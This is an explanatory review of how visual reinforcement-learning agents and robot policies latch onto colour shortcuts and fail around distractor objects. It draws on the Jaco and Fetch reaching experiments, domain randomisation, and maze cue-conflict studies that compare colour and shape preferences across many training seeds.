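# Distractor objects and shortcut features in visual reinforcement learning

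## What a visual agent sees and what counts as a shortcut

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error. It acts and occasionally receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. A visual agent works from camera images, and its task is often to reach a particular object in view, the target. Because it learns only from pixels and rewards, it may come to find the target by a simple cue that works throughout training, such as a patch of red, and then fail when something else in the scene is also red.

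In *Analysing Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents Trained with Domain Randomisation*, Dai, Arulkumaran and colleagues (2019) trained a simulated Jaco, a robot arm with six working joints, to reach a red ball. With the ball alone in the scene, the arm reached it in 99.5% of test episodes. When they added a cube of the same width and colour, success fell to about 27%. The reward for reaching the ball was unchanged, but the arm had trained only on scenes with one target and no distractors.

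### Policy, episode, reward

An agent's policy is the rule that turns what it observes into an action. For the Jaco arm, the policy is a neural network that takes in an image and outputs probabilities for five possible speeds at each of the six joints. An episode is one attempt, which starts with the ball in a new random position and ends when the arm comes within 10 cm of the ball's centre or after 100 time steps. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching the ball and 0 otherwise.

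Training adjusts the network's weights to raise the expected return, which is the sum of rewards in an episode with later rewards counted for less. A reward that arrives after *t* steps is multiplied by γ^t. Dai and colleagues set γ to 0.99, so reaching the ball 20 steps later counts for about 0.82 as much. Training therefore favours reaching the ball quickly, but the return includes no term for recognising it. The learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, makes actions more likely when they led to more reward than the network had predicted, and limits how much each update can change the policy. The same algorithm trained most of the maze, pointing and platform-game agents in this line of research, so findings about them may not carry over to agents trained with other algorithms.

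Two runs of the same training code can differ in their training seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the network's starting weights and the order of its training levels. Dai and colleagues trained with five seeds for each condition and averaged the results. Averaging can hide substantial differences between seeds.

### Three grids of numbers

What reaches the Jaco network is an image of 64 by 64 pixels, split into three colour channels: one grid of numbers for red, one for green and one for blue, 12,288 numbers in all. (Some of the agents also had proprioception, readings of the arm's own joint positions, angles and velocities. None had the ball's coordinates.) Each number conventionally runs from 0 to 255, and the pure colours look like this:

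| Colour | Red channel | Green channel | Blue channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Yellow | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Blue | 0 | 0 | 255 |
| White | 255 | 255 | 255 |

People see yellow as a distinct colour, but in an RGB image pure yellow and pure white have the same red value as pure red, while pure blue has none. Rendered objects have shading, so their colours are never this pure, but the agents' behaviour still fits the pattern. A yellow ball reduced the Jaco arm's performance about as much as the red cube did, and a blue ball reduced it much less, which led Dai and colleagues to conclude that these agents mainly detect large red components.

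The networks are convolutional. The first layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the products. Later layers do the same to the results. Every filter has separate weights for the three channels. A filter one pixel wide, the smallest possible, gives 255 for red, yellow and white if its weights are (1, 0, 0). With weights (1, −1, 0), it gives 255 for red and 0 for the other three colours in the table. Such a network therefore needs little computation to tell red from yellow, and an agent that confuses them probably does so because its training never penalised the confusion.

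Shape is harder to detect than colour because a filter has to compare neighbouring pixels, and an object may cover only a few. In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) found that when images from a popular maze game were shrunk to the usual 64 by 64 pixels, the goal object in large mazes was reduced to between one and four coloured pixels, and sometimes disappeared.

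Which cue is enough to identify an object also depends on the background. In *Visual Bias in Simulated Users*, Selder, Beylier and colleagues (2026) trained simulated human arms to point at targets in greyscale scenes. Agents trained with a black object on a black background did very well in that setting, but their performance collapsed after small changes in brightness. The researchers tentatively suggest that the agents treated any pixel above zero as object and any zero pixel as background. This simple rule would work on a black background, but the researchers did not directly test whether the agents used it.

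### Two rules with the same score

If the ball is the only red object the arm encounters in training, "go to red" and "go to the red ball" produce the same movements and the same return in every episode, so the learning algorithm has no basis for favoring either.

In a toy example, an agent scores each object as *a* times its redness plus *b* times its roundness, then moves its arm to the object with the highest score. In training, the red ball has redness 1 and roundness 1, and everything else has 0 for both, so any *a* and *b* that add up to 1 give the ball the same score. In a new scene, a red cube scores *a* and a blue ball scores *b*. Training fixed the sum of *a* and *b* but not the split between them, and which new object scores higher depends on that split. The red ball still outscores the cube whenever *b* is above zero, but if *b* is tiny, a little noise can reverse the order.

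This is called underspecification. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) apply the term to any training procedure that could return many different models that perform equally well on new data like the training data. They compare it to a system of equations with more unknowns than equations. They distinguish it from cases where the misleading cue improves the training score. Their example is a skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they already believed to be cancerous. A classifier that ignored the ink would have scored worse. The red ball is a case of underspecification because an arm that also checked for roundness would do just as well in training.

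This distinction can be tested by comparing agents from training runs that differ only in their random seed. If relying on the cue truly earns reward, the agents should share the same defect. If the task is underspecified, their defects may differ. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 such agents to reach a yellow line in a maze, then gave them a choice between a green line and a yellow gem. Many agents went for the line and others for the gem, and they mostly navigated as well as before.

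Even when a task is underspecified, different seeds may all learn the same rule. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) point out in *Goal Misgeneralization* that when two settings of a network fit the training data, random effects and the learner's inductive biases (its built-in leanings towards some solutions over others) determine which one it learns. If the bias is strong enough, every seed learns the same rule. The bias does not always favour colour. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to reach coloured shapes in small mazes and found that shape tended to influence their later choices more than colour did. Good results on a changed test also deserve some suspicion. *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) notes that a model can do well on unfamiliar data by accident in an underspecified setting, so one Jaco arm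 that ignores the red cube may just have had a lucky seed.

### Shortcut features

Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, gave the term "shortcut" its current meaning. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement but did no better than chance when the positions changed, because it had learned where the objects were rather than what they looked like. At least three rules would have worked on pictures with the original arrangement: shape, position, and the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. They define a shortcut feature as one that helps on test data drawn the same way as the training data but fails on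 data that differ systematically, whereas an intended feature works on both.

Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on what changes in the test and on what the designer wanted, as Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge. If the Jaco arm's job were to collect anything red, redness would be the intended feature and collecting the cube would be correct.

A cue-conflict test exposes a shortcut by separating two features that always occurred together in training and checking which one the agent follows. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues, 2026) formalises this test for vision-language-action models, which are robot policies that take images and a written instruction and output movements. In training, task A always comes with visual cue A, such as a certain camera angle, and task B with cue B. The test pairs task A with cue B and task B with cue A. A policy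 that has learned properly acts on the instruction and the relevant parts of the scene, while a shortcut policy acts on the cue and barely responds when the instruction changes. The paper measures how often the robot attempts the task associated with the cue, as well as how often it succeeds. A robot arm trained only on reward receives no instruction, so the experimenter has to separate features of the objects instead, putting the target's colour on one object and its shape on another.

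### Distractors and randomised scenes

A distractor is an object in view that earns no reward. It may share features with the target, as the red cube does, or share none. Selder and colleagues use the word this way, as do Brown and Young. Other authors use it more loosely. In *The Distracting Control Suite* (2021), a benchmark for agents that learn from pixels, the "distractions" are random changes to the background, the camera position and the colours of objects. The benchmark adds no rival objects, so an agent could cope with all these changes and still reach for the wrong object when a distractor is present.

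Designers also use changes of that sort as a training method called domain randomisation. They vary colours, textures or other properties of the simulated scene at random, hoping the agent will learn to rely on whatever stays constant. In an early example, *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained a network to locate objects on a table, using labelled pictures rather than reward. They randomised the lights, the camera and the texture of every surface, and put up to ten distractors on the table. The target's colour also changed from picture to picture, so the network could identify it only by size and shape.

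Dai and colleagues randomised the robot, the table, the floor and the background but left the ball red. Red therefore remained a reliable cue for the target, although a crude detector of large red areas would presumably have given false positives whenever the table or the arm was also red. The term "domain randomisation" covers procedures that close off different shortcuts, depending on what they randomise.

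### Three ways to fail

An agent that does badly in a changed scene may simply have lost its competence. Shah and colleagues describe an agent that had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When they flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map and did nothing sensible.

When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the same agent followed it, avoiding every obstacle but collecting penalties throughout. This is goal misgeneralization, the competent pursuit of a goal other than the intended one when conditions change. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two conditions: the agent earns little reward in the new setting, and its movements are better explained as the pursuit of some reward than as the output of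 an aimless mechanism. Shah and colleagues also require that the agent still be able to do the intended task. Neither definition requires the agent to have an explicit internal representation of a goal. The red-ball problem is an example of what Langosco and colleagues call observation ambiguity, where several visible features mark the goal in training but later appear separately.

The third possibility is that something irrelevant in the picture disrupts the agent's behavior, even with no rival object involved. *KAGE-Bench* (Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues, 2026) uses a platform game in which the picture can change while the physics and rewards stay fixed, so any drop in performance must come from how the agent responds to the image. Changing only the background cut the average success rate (the share of episodes in which the agent completes the task) from 90% to 42%, which is lower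 than the 59% achieved by a policy that holds down "right" and "jump" and ignores the screen. The size of the drop varied widely. Agents trained on a plain black background failed almost completely on visual noise, while switching from one photograph to another lowered the success rate by about a tenth.

These failures need different remedies, but a success rate doesn't distinguish them. The Jaco arm's 27% success rate would be the same whether the arm went straight to the cube, steered for a point between the two red objects, or moved erratically. Separating these cases requires the wrong-object rate, which is the share of attempts directed at a distractor, or at least a record of where the arm went.

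Researchers have therefore studied the problem in several ways. Distractor tests on robot arms measure how much a second object hurts performance and which of its features are responsible, but usually don't show what the arm did instead. Cue-conflict tests show which of two features an agent follows, provided it stays competent enough for its choice to be meaningful. Gradually changing brightness, contrast or size can locate the point at which a cue stops working. Researchers also look for the cue inside the agent using saliency maps (pictures of which parts of the image most affect the network's output), studies of single filters and direct edits to the network, but only the edits show that the behaviour depends on the cue. Theory and experiments with image classifiers address why a network would come to rely on colour, though a classifier does not have to act on what it sees. Retraining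 in altered scenes tests whether removing the cue removes the failure. Robot models that learn from demonstrations show whether any of this persists under a different training method, though these models also receive a written instruction telling them which object to reach.

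## Distractor tests on simulated robot arms

Dai and colleagues trained two robots to reach a red ball, the Jaco arm and a Fetch, which is a wheeled robot with a seven-jointed arm. The Fetch agents failed in a different pattern from the Jaco agents. The red cube ruined performance on both robots, but a yellow ball had little effect on the Fetch agents. The two robots shared the algorithm, network design, reward and ball colour, so the difference must come from the scenery, the way the network controls the arm, the inputs besides the camera, or luck.

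### Two robots, forty agents

In the Fetch task, the ball lay on a table within a 21 by 31 cm area, and the network moved the gripper directly, by up to 5 cm along each of three axes per step. In the Jaco task, the ball could be anywhere in a 40 cm cube, and the network had to set the speed of every joint. The Jaco task is harder, particularly without proprioception, because the arm looks much the same all over and its pose is hard to tell from a small image.

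For each robot, Dai and colleagues trained agents with and without domain randomisation, and with and without proprioception. They used five seeds for each combination, for a total of 40 agents. Each trained for up to about 20 million time steps, which took a day on a single graphics card. The agents trained with randomisation saw new colours, textures and colour gradients on everything but the ball at every time step.

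The tests used a fixed grid of ball positions, 80 for the Fetch and 250 for the Jaco, and the agents always took their most probable action. The time limit dropped from 100 steps to 20, which is about three seconds, so that an arm wandering around would seldom hit the ball by accident. The distractors, which no agent had met in training, were a yellow sphere of the same size as the ball, a blue sphere and a red cube. These are the success rates for two kinds of agent, both trained without randomisation:

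| Agent | Ball alone | With yellow sphere | With blue sphere | With red cube |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jaco, camera only | 99.5% | 28.1% | 72.0% | 27.4% |
| Fetch, camera and proprioception | 100% | 87.5% | 99.5% | 24.3% |

The Fetch agents could evidently tell red from yellow, but they seem to have barely distinguished a ball from a cube. Dai and colleagues infer that these agents had learned to detect colour, which was all that training required. For the Jaco, they base their conclusion about large red components on the nearly equal losses to the yellow sphere and the cube.

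The blue sphere complicates that conclusion, because it contains no red and still lowered the Jaco's performance by 27 percentage points. Some of the drop must therefore come from the mere presence of an unfamiliar object. If that effect is the same for every sphere, the red in the yellow sphere accounts for about 44 of the 71 points lost with that sphere.

### Red, or red minus green

A small calculation illustrates how slight the difference between the two robots could be, though Dai and colleagues did not extract any such formula from their networks. Suppose an agent scores each object and moves towards the one with the highest score. The ball is five pixels wide, so its disc covers about 19.6 pixels, while a cube of the same width, seen face-on, covers 25. All colours are pure, with no shading.

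| Object | Red value of one pixel | Red, summed over the object | Red minus green, summed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red ball (target) | 255 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Yellow sphere | 255 | 5,000 | 0 |
| Blue sphere | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red cube | 255 | 6,375 | 6,375 |

An agent that scores objects by the red channel alone should have trouble with the yellow sphere and the red cube but not the blue sphere. The Jaco roughly fits this pattern, apart from its unexplained drop in performance with the blue sphere. An agent that scores by red minus green should have trouble only with the cube, which is close to what the Fetch did. The two rules differ only in the weight on the green channel, 0 or −1. With a weight of −0.5, the yellow sphere would score half as much as the ball. The ball would still score higher, but shadows and glare could more easily close the gap. This may be why the Fetch's performance fell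 12 points with the yellow sphere and hardly at all with the blue one.

The background may explain why training left the Jaco with a weight near zero and the other robot with a negative one. The Jaco stands on a green floor, which contributes hardly any red, so the red channel is enough to pick out the ball. White and light grey surfaces also have high red values, so an agent that sees a lot of them has to subtract another channel. This is a guess, and the comparison isn't clean because the two agents in the first table also differ in proprioception. Averages over five seeds can't show whether every Jaco agent ignored green or only most of them did. Researchers have since studied that question in mazes with far more seeds.

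The cube also looks larger than the ball, according to the calculations in the table. Its face has 4/π times the area of the ball's disc, or about 27% more, and seen corner-on it has 2.2 times the area. Dai and colleagues never varied size separately, so an arm that failed in the presence of the cube may have been following red regardless of shape, or following the larger patch of red. An agent that followed the larger patch would ignore a small red cube and go for a large red ball. A fairer test would shrink the cube until it covered as many pixels as the target, then add a second red ball of a different size.

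### Where the arm went

The dimensions of the task give a slight clue to what the arms may have been doing when they failed. An arm counts as reaching the ball if it comes within 10 cm, a generous margin when the whole target area measures 21 by 31 cm. If a cube stands in the middle of that area, a circle around it with a radius of 10 cm covers 48% of the places where the ball can be. A Fetch arm that always went straight to the cube would therefore still count as reaching the ball in about half the episodes.

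The next table extends this arithmetic, again not from the study, to three simple behaviours. The first figure in each cell is for a distractor in the middle of the target range, and the second is for one in a corner. For the Jaco, the distractor stands on the floor of the range. The calculation assumes that ball positions are evenly spread and ignores balls that the gripper happens to pass on its way.

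| Behaviour | Fetch | Jaco |
|---|---|---|
| Always goes to the distractor | 48% / 12% | 3% / 1% |
| Aims halfway between the two objects | 100% / 48% | 26% / 7% |
| Picks one of the two at random | 74% / 56% | 52% / 50% |
| Observed with the red cube | 24.3% | 27.4% |

The Fetch's 24.3% is too low for an agent that chooses between the ball and the cube at random or aims for the midpoint between them, but it is well within the range for one that always goes to the cube. The Jaco's 27.4% is much too high for that. It is close to the score expected from aiming for the midpoint when the cube is in the middle of the floor, and a network that averages the positions of all the red it sees might well do this. But the match depends on where the cube was, and an arm that sometimes found the ball and sometimes moved aimlessly could get the same score. So the Fetch may always have gone to the cube while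 the Jaco did something less clear-cut, even though their scores are nearly identical. A plot of the gripper's final positions would probably have shown what each arm was doing.

The three-second time limit adds another ambiguity. An arm that went to the cube first, got no result and then moved on to the ball could easily run out of time. The agent would then have failed despite correcting its wrong first choice, which is important to know when trying to repair it.

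In *Learning more with the same effort*, Güitta-López, Boal and López-López (2023) tested a simulated reaching arm with the camera moved and turned, and reported the maximum failure distance alongside the success rate. Recording this distance takes no extra effort and separates near misses from large ones. It would not identify a distractor as the cause unless someone also measured the distance to the distractor.

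Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025), in *Distracted Robot*, tested five vision-language-action models in 6,000 cluttered simulated scenes. They sorted failures by whether the robot never reached the target, reached it but could not grasp it, or went wrong afterwards. Two of the models succeeded in 47% and 48% of scenes, but one was better at reaching the correct object and the other at grasping it. Fewer than half of the first model's successes came in scenes where the second also succeeded. When robots failed to reach the target, they often picked up the wrong object, such as a screwdriver instead of a spoon. Later studies of robot models count such errors systematically.

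### Randomised surroundings

Randomising everything except the ball appeared to protect agents from distractors. Without randomisation, the Jaco agents with proprioception fell to 45.1% beside a sphere of another colour and to 25.8% beside the red cube. Agents trained with randomisation scored 98.7% and 97.0% in the same tests. The ball stayed red during their training, but other surfaces also turned red at random. Presumably the agents had to learn something more about the ball, such as its size or outline, to pick it out on a red table.

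The Jaco agents trained with randomised visuals but without proprioception did almost perfectly on randomised scenes. On the simulator's plain scene, with no distractor, they reached the ball only 65.0% of the time, even though plain visuals are simpler than almost anything that randomisation produces. Dai and colleagues describe this as a kind of overfitting to the randomised visuals. They also tested whether the constant flicker of colours caused the gap by training agents on scenery that changed only between episodes. The gap remained, but it disappears when agents have proprioception.

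Distractors lowered these agents' success rate only slightly further, to 64.0% with the sphere of another colour and 63.6% with the red cube. It is more informative to compare each agent's score with and without the distractor, as Dai and colleagues recommend, than to compare the two arms' scores with the cube. By that measure, the cube lowers the randomised arm's score by about one point and the unrandomised arm's by 72. Treating the gap between 63.6% for the randomised arm and 27.4% for the unrandomised arm as robustness to distractors would be misleading, because the randomised arm already fails a third of the time without a distractor. An average of 65% can't show whether the cube has no influence or derails some episodes that would have failed anyway.

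Randomisation did not help with everything. In dimmer light, the randomised Jaco agents with proprioception fell to 44.2%, below the 58.7% of those trained on plain scenes. Moving the camera by 20 cm left both below 40%. A reflective floor, which no agent had seen in training, hardly affected the randomised agents (94.6%), but the others fell to 61.8%. The same randomised agents that resisted the cube were the worst of the Jaco agents in dim light, so resistance to a distractor is evidently not part of a general robustness to visual changes.

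Güitta-López and colleagues randomised parts of their simulation during training, which raised accuracy by about 25% on average when camera positions and angles changed. Their arm never encountered a distractor object, so the result doesn't show whether this training reduces shortcuts based on colour.

### Joint readings and crude vision

Oddly, proprioception made Fetch agents trained without randomisation easier to mislead. The red cube harmed the performance of agents that received readings of their own joints much more than that of agents that had only the camera.

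Dai and colleagues attribute this to the demands of training. A camera-only agent has to locate both the ball and its own gripper in the image and bring them together. An agent with joint readings already has its gripper's position, so it only needs vision to find the ball, and a crude colour detector is enough for that. On this account, the camera-only agents learned something slightly more sophisticated than colour because they had to locate more in the image.

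It is a plausible story, but other results from the same study fit it badly. If joint readings relieved the network of looking for the arm, then hiding the arm should do little harm to agents that have them. When the researchers made the robot invisible, nearly every agent dropped to about zero, including the Fetch agents with proprioception. The Jaco agents with proprioception and no randomisation scored 0.1%. Only the Jaco agents with both proprioception and randomisation carried on, at 91.6%, and those were the ones that resisted the cube best. (For the Fetch there is another explanation. The robot fills so much of the picture that removing it may simply confuse the network, whatever the network uses it for.)

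The pattern does not hold for the other robot either. The cube did about as much damage to the unrandomised Jaco with joint readings (25.8%) as without them (27.4%). Proprioception may leave vision cruder under some conditions, but two robots and five seeds per condition are weak evidence for a general rule, and the Jaco is a counterexample. Saliency maps and pictures of the filters from the same agents give further hints about what the networks attended to, though the maps did not always agree with the test scores.

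### Nine positions for the distractor

In the main tests each distractor might have stood in an unusually good or bad place. Dai and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement with distractors at nine positions on the table or floor, using only the best of the five seeds in each condition, and concluded that position has a relatively small effect. The results with the red cube are hard to square with that:

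| Agent | Main test, all seeds | Nine positions, best seed |
|---|---|---|
| Jaco, plain training, camera only | 27.4% | 18% |
| Jaco, plain training, with proprioception | 25.8% | 20% |
| Fetch, plain training, with proprioception | 24.3% | 35% |
| Jaco, randomised, camera only | 63.6% | 41% |
| Jaco, randomised, with proprioception | 97.0% | 46% |
| Fetch, randomised | over 90% | about 50% |

The conclusion is reasonable for the agents trained on plain scenes, whose scores change by about ten points in either direction. For most of the randomised agents, the score roughly halves. Choosing the best seed should have raised the scores in the second column. The best randomised camera-only Jaco agent reached the ball about 80% of the time with no distractor, well above its condition's average of 65%, but it reached the ball only 41% of the time with the cube.

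The 46% comes with a spread of 9 percentage points, which makes this more puzzling. If that is a standard deviation across the nine positions, none of them can have scored much above 70%, because a single value near 97% would have made the spread far larger. The scores at the nine positions might then be close to one another, as the researchers say, but all differ from the main test result. Either the original position was unusually harmless or the two tests differed in some other respect.

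A sphere of another colour did not cause the same collapse. With it present, the randomised Jaco with proprioception scored 98.7% in the main test and 91% over the nine positions. If the agent were generally sensitive to where objects stand, its score would presumably have collapsed here too. The collapse is specific to the object that shares the target's colour, which suggests that randomising the background left more of the colour shortcut in place than the 97.0% score implies. Randomisation helped in both tests (46% is still more than twice 20%), but the size of the benefit is very uncertain. In the nine-position test, the supposed effect of proprioception on the unrandomised Fetch also shrinks to the difference between 44% without it and 35% with it, from one seed each.

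### Later tests with other robots

Dai and colleagues published a peer-reviewed version in the journal *Neurocomputing* in July 2022. Nobody appears to have repeated the experiment with the same arms and objects, but several groups have run similar ones.

*Masked Visual Pre-training for Motor Control* (2022) tested distractors that differed from the target object in color, shape or size alone. It used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots to pick up a blue box 4.5 cm wide, with an image network pretrained on other images. At test time, it added a green box of the same size, a blue sphere of the same width, or a blue box 6 cm wide. The green box and the blue sphere lowered the success rate only marginally. With the larger blue box, the success rate was about 50%, which suggests that the robot picked one of the two boxes at random.

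The simplest explanation of the 50% success rate with the larger box is that this robot recognised colour and shape and hardly used size. The larger box shows 78% more area than the target, so an agent with a strict preference for the largest patch of the right colour would have chosen it nearly every time, and its success rate would have been close to zero. Such a preference could otherwise explain, without any knowledge of shape, why the sphere did little harm here while the cube did harm in the red ball experiment. The sphere covers about a fifth less of the picture than the target box, whereas the cube covered more than the target ball.

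The pre-trained image network may be the reason. In *RRL*, Shah and Kumar (2021) trained a simulated robot hand with reward and 25 human demonstrations, using visual features from a network that had learned to classify everyday photographs. They then added a new object to the scene with random colour, position, size and shape. The hand performed better than a rival system that had learned its visual features from the task alone. Because all four properties varied at once, the test doesn't show which one caused trouble for the rival. A network trained to distinguish a thousand kinds of object would plausibly already have features for shape, whereas the Fetch and Jaco networks started from random weights and had only the red ball to learn from.

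Other experiments include distractors in training from the start, so that an agent can learn to ignore them. In *An Investigation into Pre-Training Object-Centric Representations for Reinforcement Learning* (2023), agents had to find a fixed target object and avoid others. Most kinds of image network reached success rates above 80%, except those pre-trained to compress the whole picture into a single list of numbers. One of these solved the task well without distractors, so its difficulty was in keeping several objects separate. This failure differs from the Jaco's because an agent whose input blurs two objects together can't choose correctly, whatever its reward. The same study also includes a version where a three-fingered robot has to touch the target with one finger.

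Training with distractors doesn't always prepare a model for unfamiliar ones. Chapin, Dellandrea and Chen (2025), in *Is an object-centric representation beneficial for robotic manipulation?*, trained a simulated arm on 2,000 demonstrations of pushing a red cube to a goal, with other objects of varying shape and colour in the scene. One model, which used an image network called R3M, succeeded in 88% of tests with familiar distractors, 76% with distractors of new sizes, and only 26% with distractors of new colours. A second model, which first divides the picture into separate objects, succeeded in 69% of tests with familiar distractors and about 55% with either new sizes or new colours. Changing the distractors' colour therefore hurt the R3M model far more than changing their size, even though the target stayed the same. This drop may be due to the novelty of the colours as much as any resemblance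 to red. R3M is pre-trained, so pre-training alone evidently doesn't guarantee robustness to new distractors.

In *WorldAug*, Kabir, He and colleagues (2026) also compared colour and shape on a physical robot. They fine-tuned a vision-language-action model on 480 recorded episodes, many with distractors, then placed the target among objects that shared either its colour or its shape. With one distractor, the robot succeeded in 86% of trials when the other object shared the target's colour and 93% when it shared the shape. With six distractors, the figures were 21% and 78%. Picking at random among seven objects would succeed 14% of the time, so the robot made very little use of shape when all seven were the same colour. Testing with just one distractor, as in the Fetch and Jaco experiments, would have shown only a seven-point difference.

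## Tests that force a choice between colour and shape

The robot arms always had the red ball in view, so every test scene contained a correct answer. A cue-conflict test can instead remove the target and leave two objects that each share one of its features. Langosco and colleagues ran such a test in a maze game. During training, their agent earned a reward for reaching a yellow diagonal line placed at random in each new maze. They then replaced the line with a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, both placed at random. The agent took the gem 89% of the time (n = 102), excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to get there. It navigated well, apart from occasionally getting stuck in a corner.

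Random placement matters because other agents in the same paper learned to head for a location, such as the right-hand end of a platform-game level. The agent could not find the yellow line this way, so it must have relied on what the line looked like.

### What the mouse could see

Ramanauskas and Şimşek re-examined this experiment and found that the agent often could not see both objects. In the largest mazes, which are 25 squares wide, shrinking the picture to the agent's 64 by 64 pixels leaves each square two or three pixels across. In a sample of 100 levels, shrinking erased the line in about half and the gem in about a fifth. The drawings were also flawed, because the gem was a slightly different yellow from the line the agent had trained on and the red line contained a few yellow pixels.

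A rough calculation, which is in neither paper, shows how much this could matter. Suppose an agent with no preference goes to whichever object it can see, and picks at random if it sees both or neither. The gem is visible 80% of the time and the line only 50%, so this agent would take the gem in 65% of trials. An agent that always went for a visible gem would take it in 85% to 90%. The observed 89% is about what a complete preference for the gem would produce, and it is too far above 65% to be chance in 102 trials. The preference looks real, but about half of the trials did not test it because the agent could not see the red line.

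### A hundred agents in a smaller maze

To remove these problems, Ramanauskas and Şimşek fixed the maze at 5 by 5 squares, which makes each square about 13 pixels wide. They redrew the line and the gem in the eight colours that come from setting each RGB channel to 0 or 255. They also removed dead ends, so that the agent could always reach one object without crossing the other. Training an agent now took 40 minutes on a graphics card instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents. The first agent chose the yellow gem over the red line, as in the original experiment.

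They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their training seed, and tested each on the same 1,000 new mazes. They recorded which object the agent took first and how many steps it needed. The step count shows whether taking an object first reflects a preference, since an agent that wanders at random also reaches one object before the other. A trained agent takes about 4 steps on average, and one that moves at random takes 96.

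Even a competent agent sometimes steps on the wrong object because it is on the way. To measure how often, Ramanauskas and Şimşek put one agent in mazes with a yellow line and an invisible object. It stepped on the invisible object first about 20% of the time, so they treat taking an object first 80% of the time as a full preference for it. If an agent heads for the gem in a fraction *p* of mazes, it should take the gem first in about 20% + 60% × *p* of them. A rate of 50% still means no preference, and 20% means a full preference for the other object. A rate well above 80% suggests that the agent is avoiding the other object.

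When the choice was between a red line and the yellow gem, most of the 100 agents strongly preferred the gem, and several had no preference but navigated just as well. When the line was green, the same agents split between the line and the gem. When it was blue, they went for the gem, but some lost much of their ability to navigate. A general preference for colour over shape would explain the results with the red line but not the green one, since green looks no more yellow than red does, to a person at least.

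### Finding yellow through red or through green

Pure yellow is bright in both the red and the green channel, so an agent can find a yellow line through either channel or both, for the same reward. Ramanauskas and Şimşek propose that different seeds lead to different methods. An agent that learned to find yellow through the green channel follows the green line, while one that learned to use the red channel can hardly detect that line and takes the gem.

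A simple, illustrative scoring rule helps to check this, though the researchers did not extract it from the networks. Suppose the agent gives an object *r* points for being bright in the red channel, *g* points for being bright in the green channel and *s* points for being a line, then goes to the object with the most points.

| Object | Points |
|---|---|
| Yellow line (target) | *r* + *g* + *s* |
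| Yellow gem | *r* + *g* |
| Red line | *r* + *s* |
| Green line | *g* + *s* |

An agent that relies on red has a large *r* and a *g* near zero, so it strongly prefers the gem to the green line, as the researchers suggest. For an agent that relies on green, the gem and the green line are equally bright in the channel it relies on. It will choose the line only if *s* is above zero, meaning that shape affects its choice, or if *r* is slightly negative, so that the red in the gem lowers the gem's score. The choice of channel can thus explain why an agent stops preferring the gem, but a preference for the line needs a further explanation.

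The rule also predicts that agents relying on red will be drawn to the red line about as much as the others are drawn to the green one, but in the first tests they were not. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspected that the difference came from the game's background textures, whose colours are unevenly spread over the three channels. When they trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds, the results for the red and green lines were much more alike. Grey backgrounds also removed the difference, though many more agents lost their way. These results lend some support to the guess that the Jaco arm relied on red because it stood on a green floor.

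On black backgrounds, the researchers could also test the colour channels directly by offering a red line and a green line. The agents split about evenly between the two. Many had no strong preference, which suggests that they used both channels. Those that preferred the red line navigated somewhat worse, perhaps because of the colours of the walls or the mouse.

An even split among 100 agents suggests that experiments with few seeds can mislead. If each agent had a 50% chance of relying on either channel, at least four agents in a group of five would rely on the same one 37.5% of the time. The Jaco and Fetch arms reacted differently to a yellow sphere, but with five seeds each, some of that difference could be luck.

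If the channel account is right, agents that prefer the green line to the red line should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line, because both choices show that the agent relies on green. Ramanauskas and Şimşek fitted a straight line to the two preferences and got an R² of 0.56, so one preference accounts for 56% of the variation in the other, which is less than they had expected.

The scoring rule may explain the scatter. The choice between the green and red lines depends on whether *g* is larger than *r*, but the choice between the gem and the red line depends on whether *g* is larger than *s*. The two preferences would match closely if every agent gave shape the same weight, and less closely if the weight varied. One agent, which the researchers call Agent-8894 after its seed, preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the gem. Positive weights on red and green alone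 cannot produce that order, because the gem has both colours and each line has only one. The researchers guess that this agent learned the line shape and also has a weaker preference for green.

### A white line and a red line

White is bright in all three channels, so a white target gives an agent even more ways to succeed. Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 512 agents to reach a white line on a black background and tested each with 11 pairs of objects. They then searched the results for unusual agents:

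- Agent-2875 did worse than random movement when both lines were pure red, green or blue, and was strongly drawn to purple lines.
- Agent-2505 had no colour preference in any test and navigated very well in all of them.
- Agent-439 was the only one of the 512 that strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line while remaining highly capable.

With 1,000 mazes per test, chance can shift an agent's score by only a few percentage points, so these oddities are real properties of the agents. How common they are is much less certain, because one case in 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 90 to 1 in 20,000.

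Agent-439 is arguably most interesting because it suggests that shape mattered to most of the other 511 agents, though Ramanauskas and Şimşek don't draw this conclusion. A white gem has blue in it and a yellow line does not, so an agent that uses the blue channel and ignores shape should prefer the gem. Most of the agents apparently used blue, because the researchers list two as outliers for not preferring a white line to a yellow one. Yet almost none of them strongly preferred the white gem to the yellow line. Unless nearly all gave blue a trivial weight, the line shape must have made up for the lack of blue.

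The researchers also trained 100 agents to reach a red line on a black background. They expected every agent to learn the same thing, because pure red is visible in only one channel. But when they offered a yellow line and a red gem, the agents again split about evenly between the two, and the researchers did not explain why.

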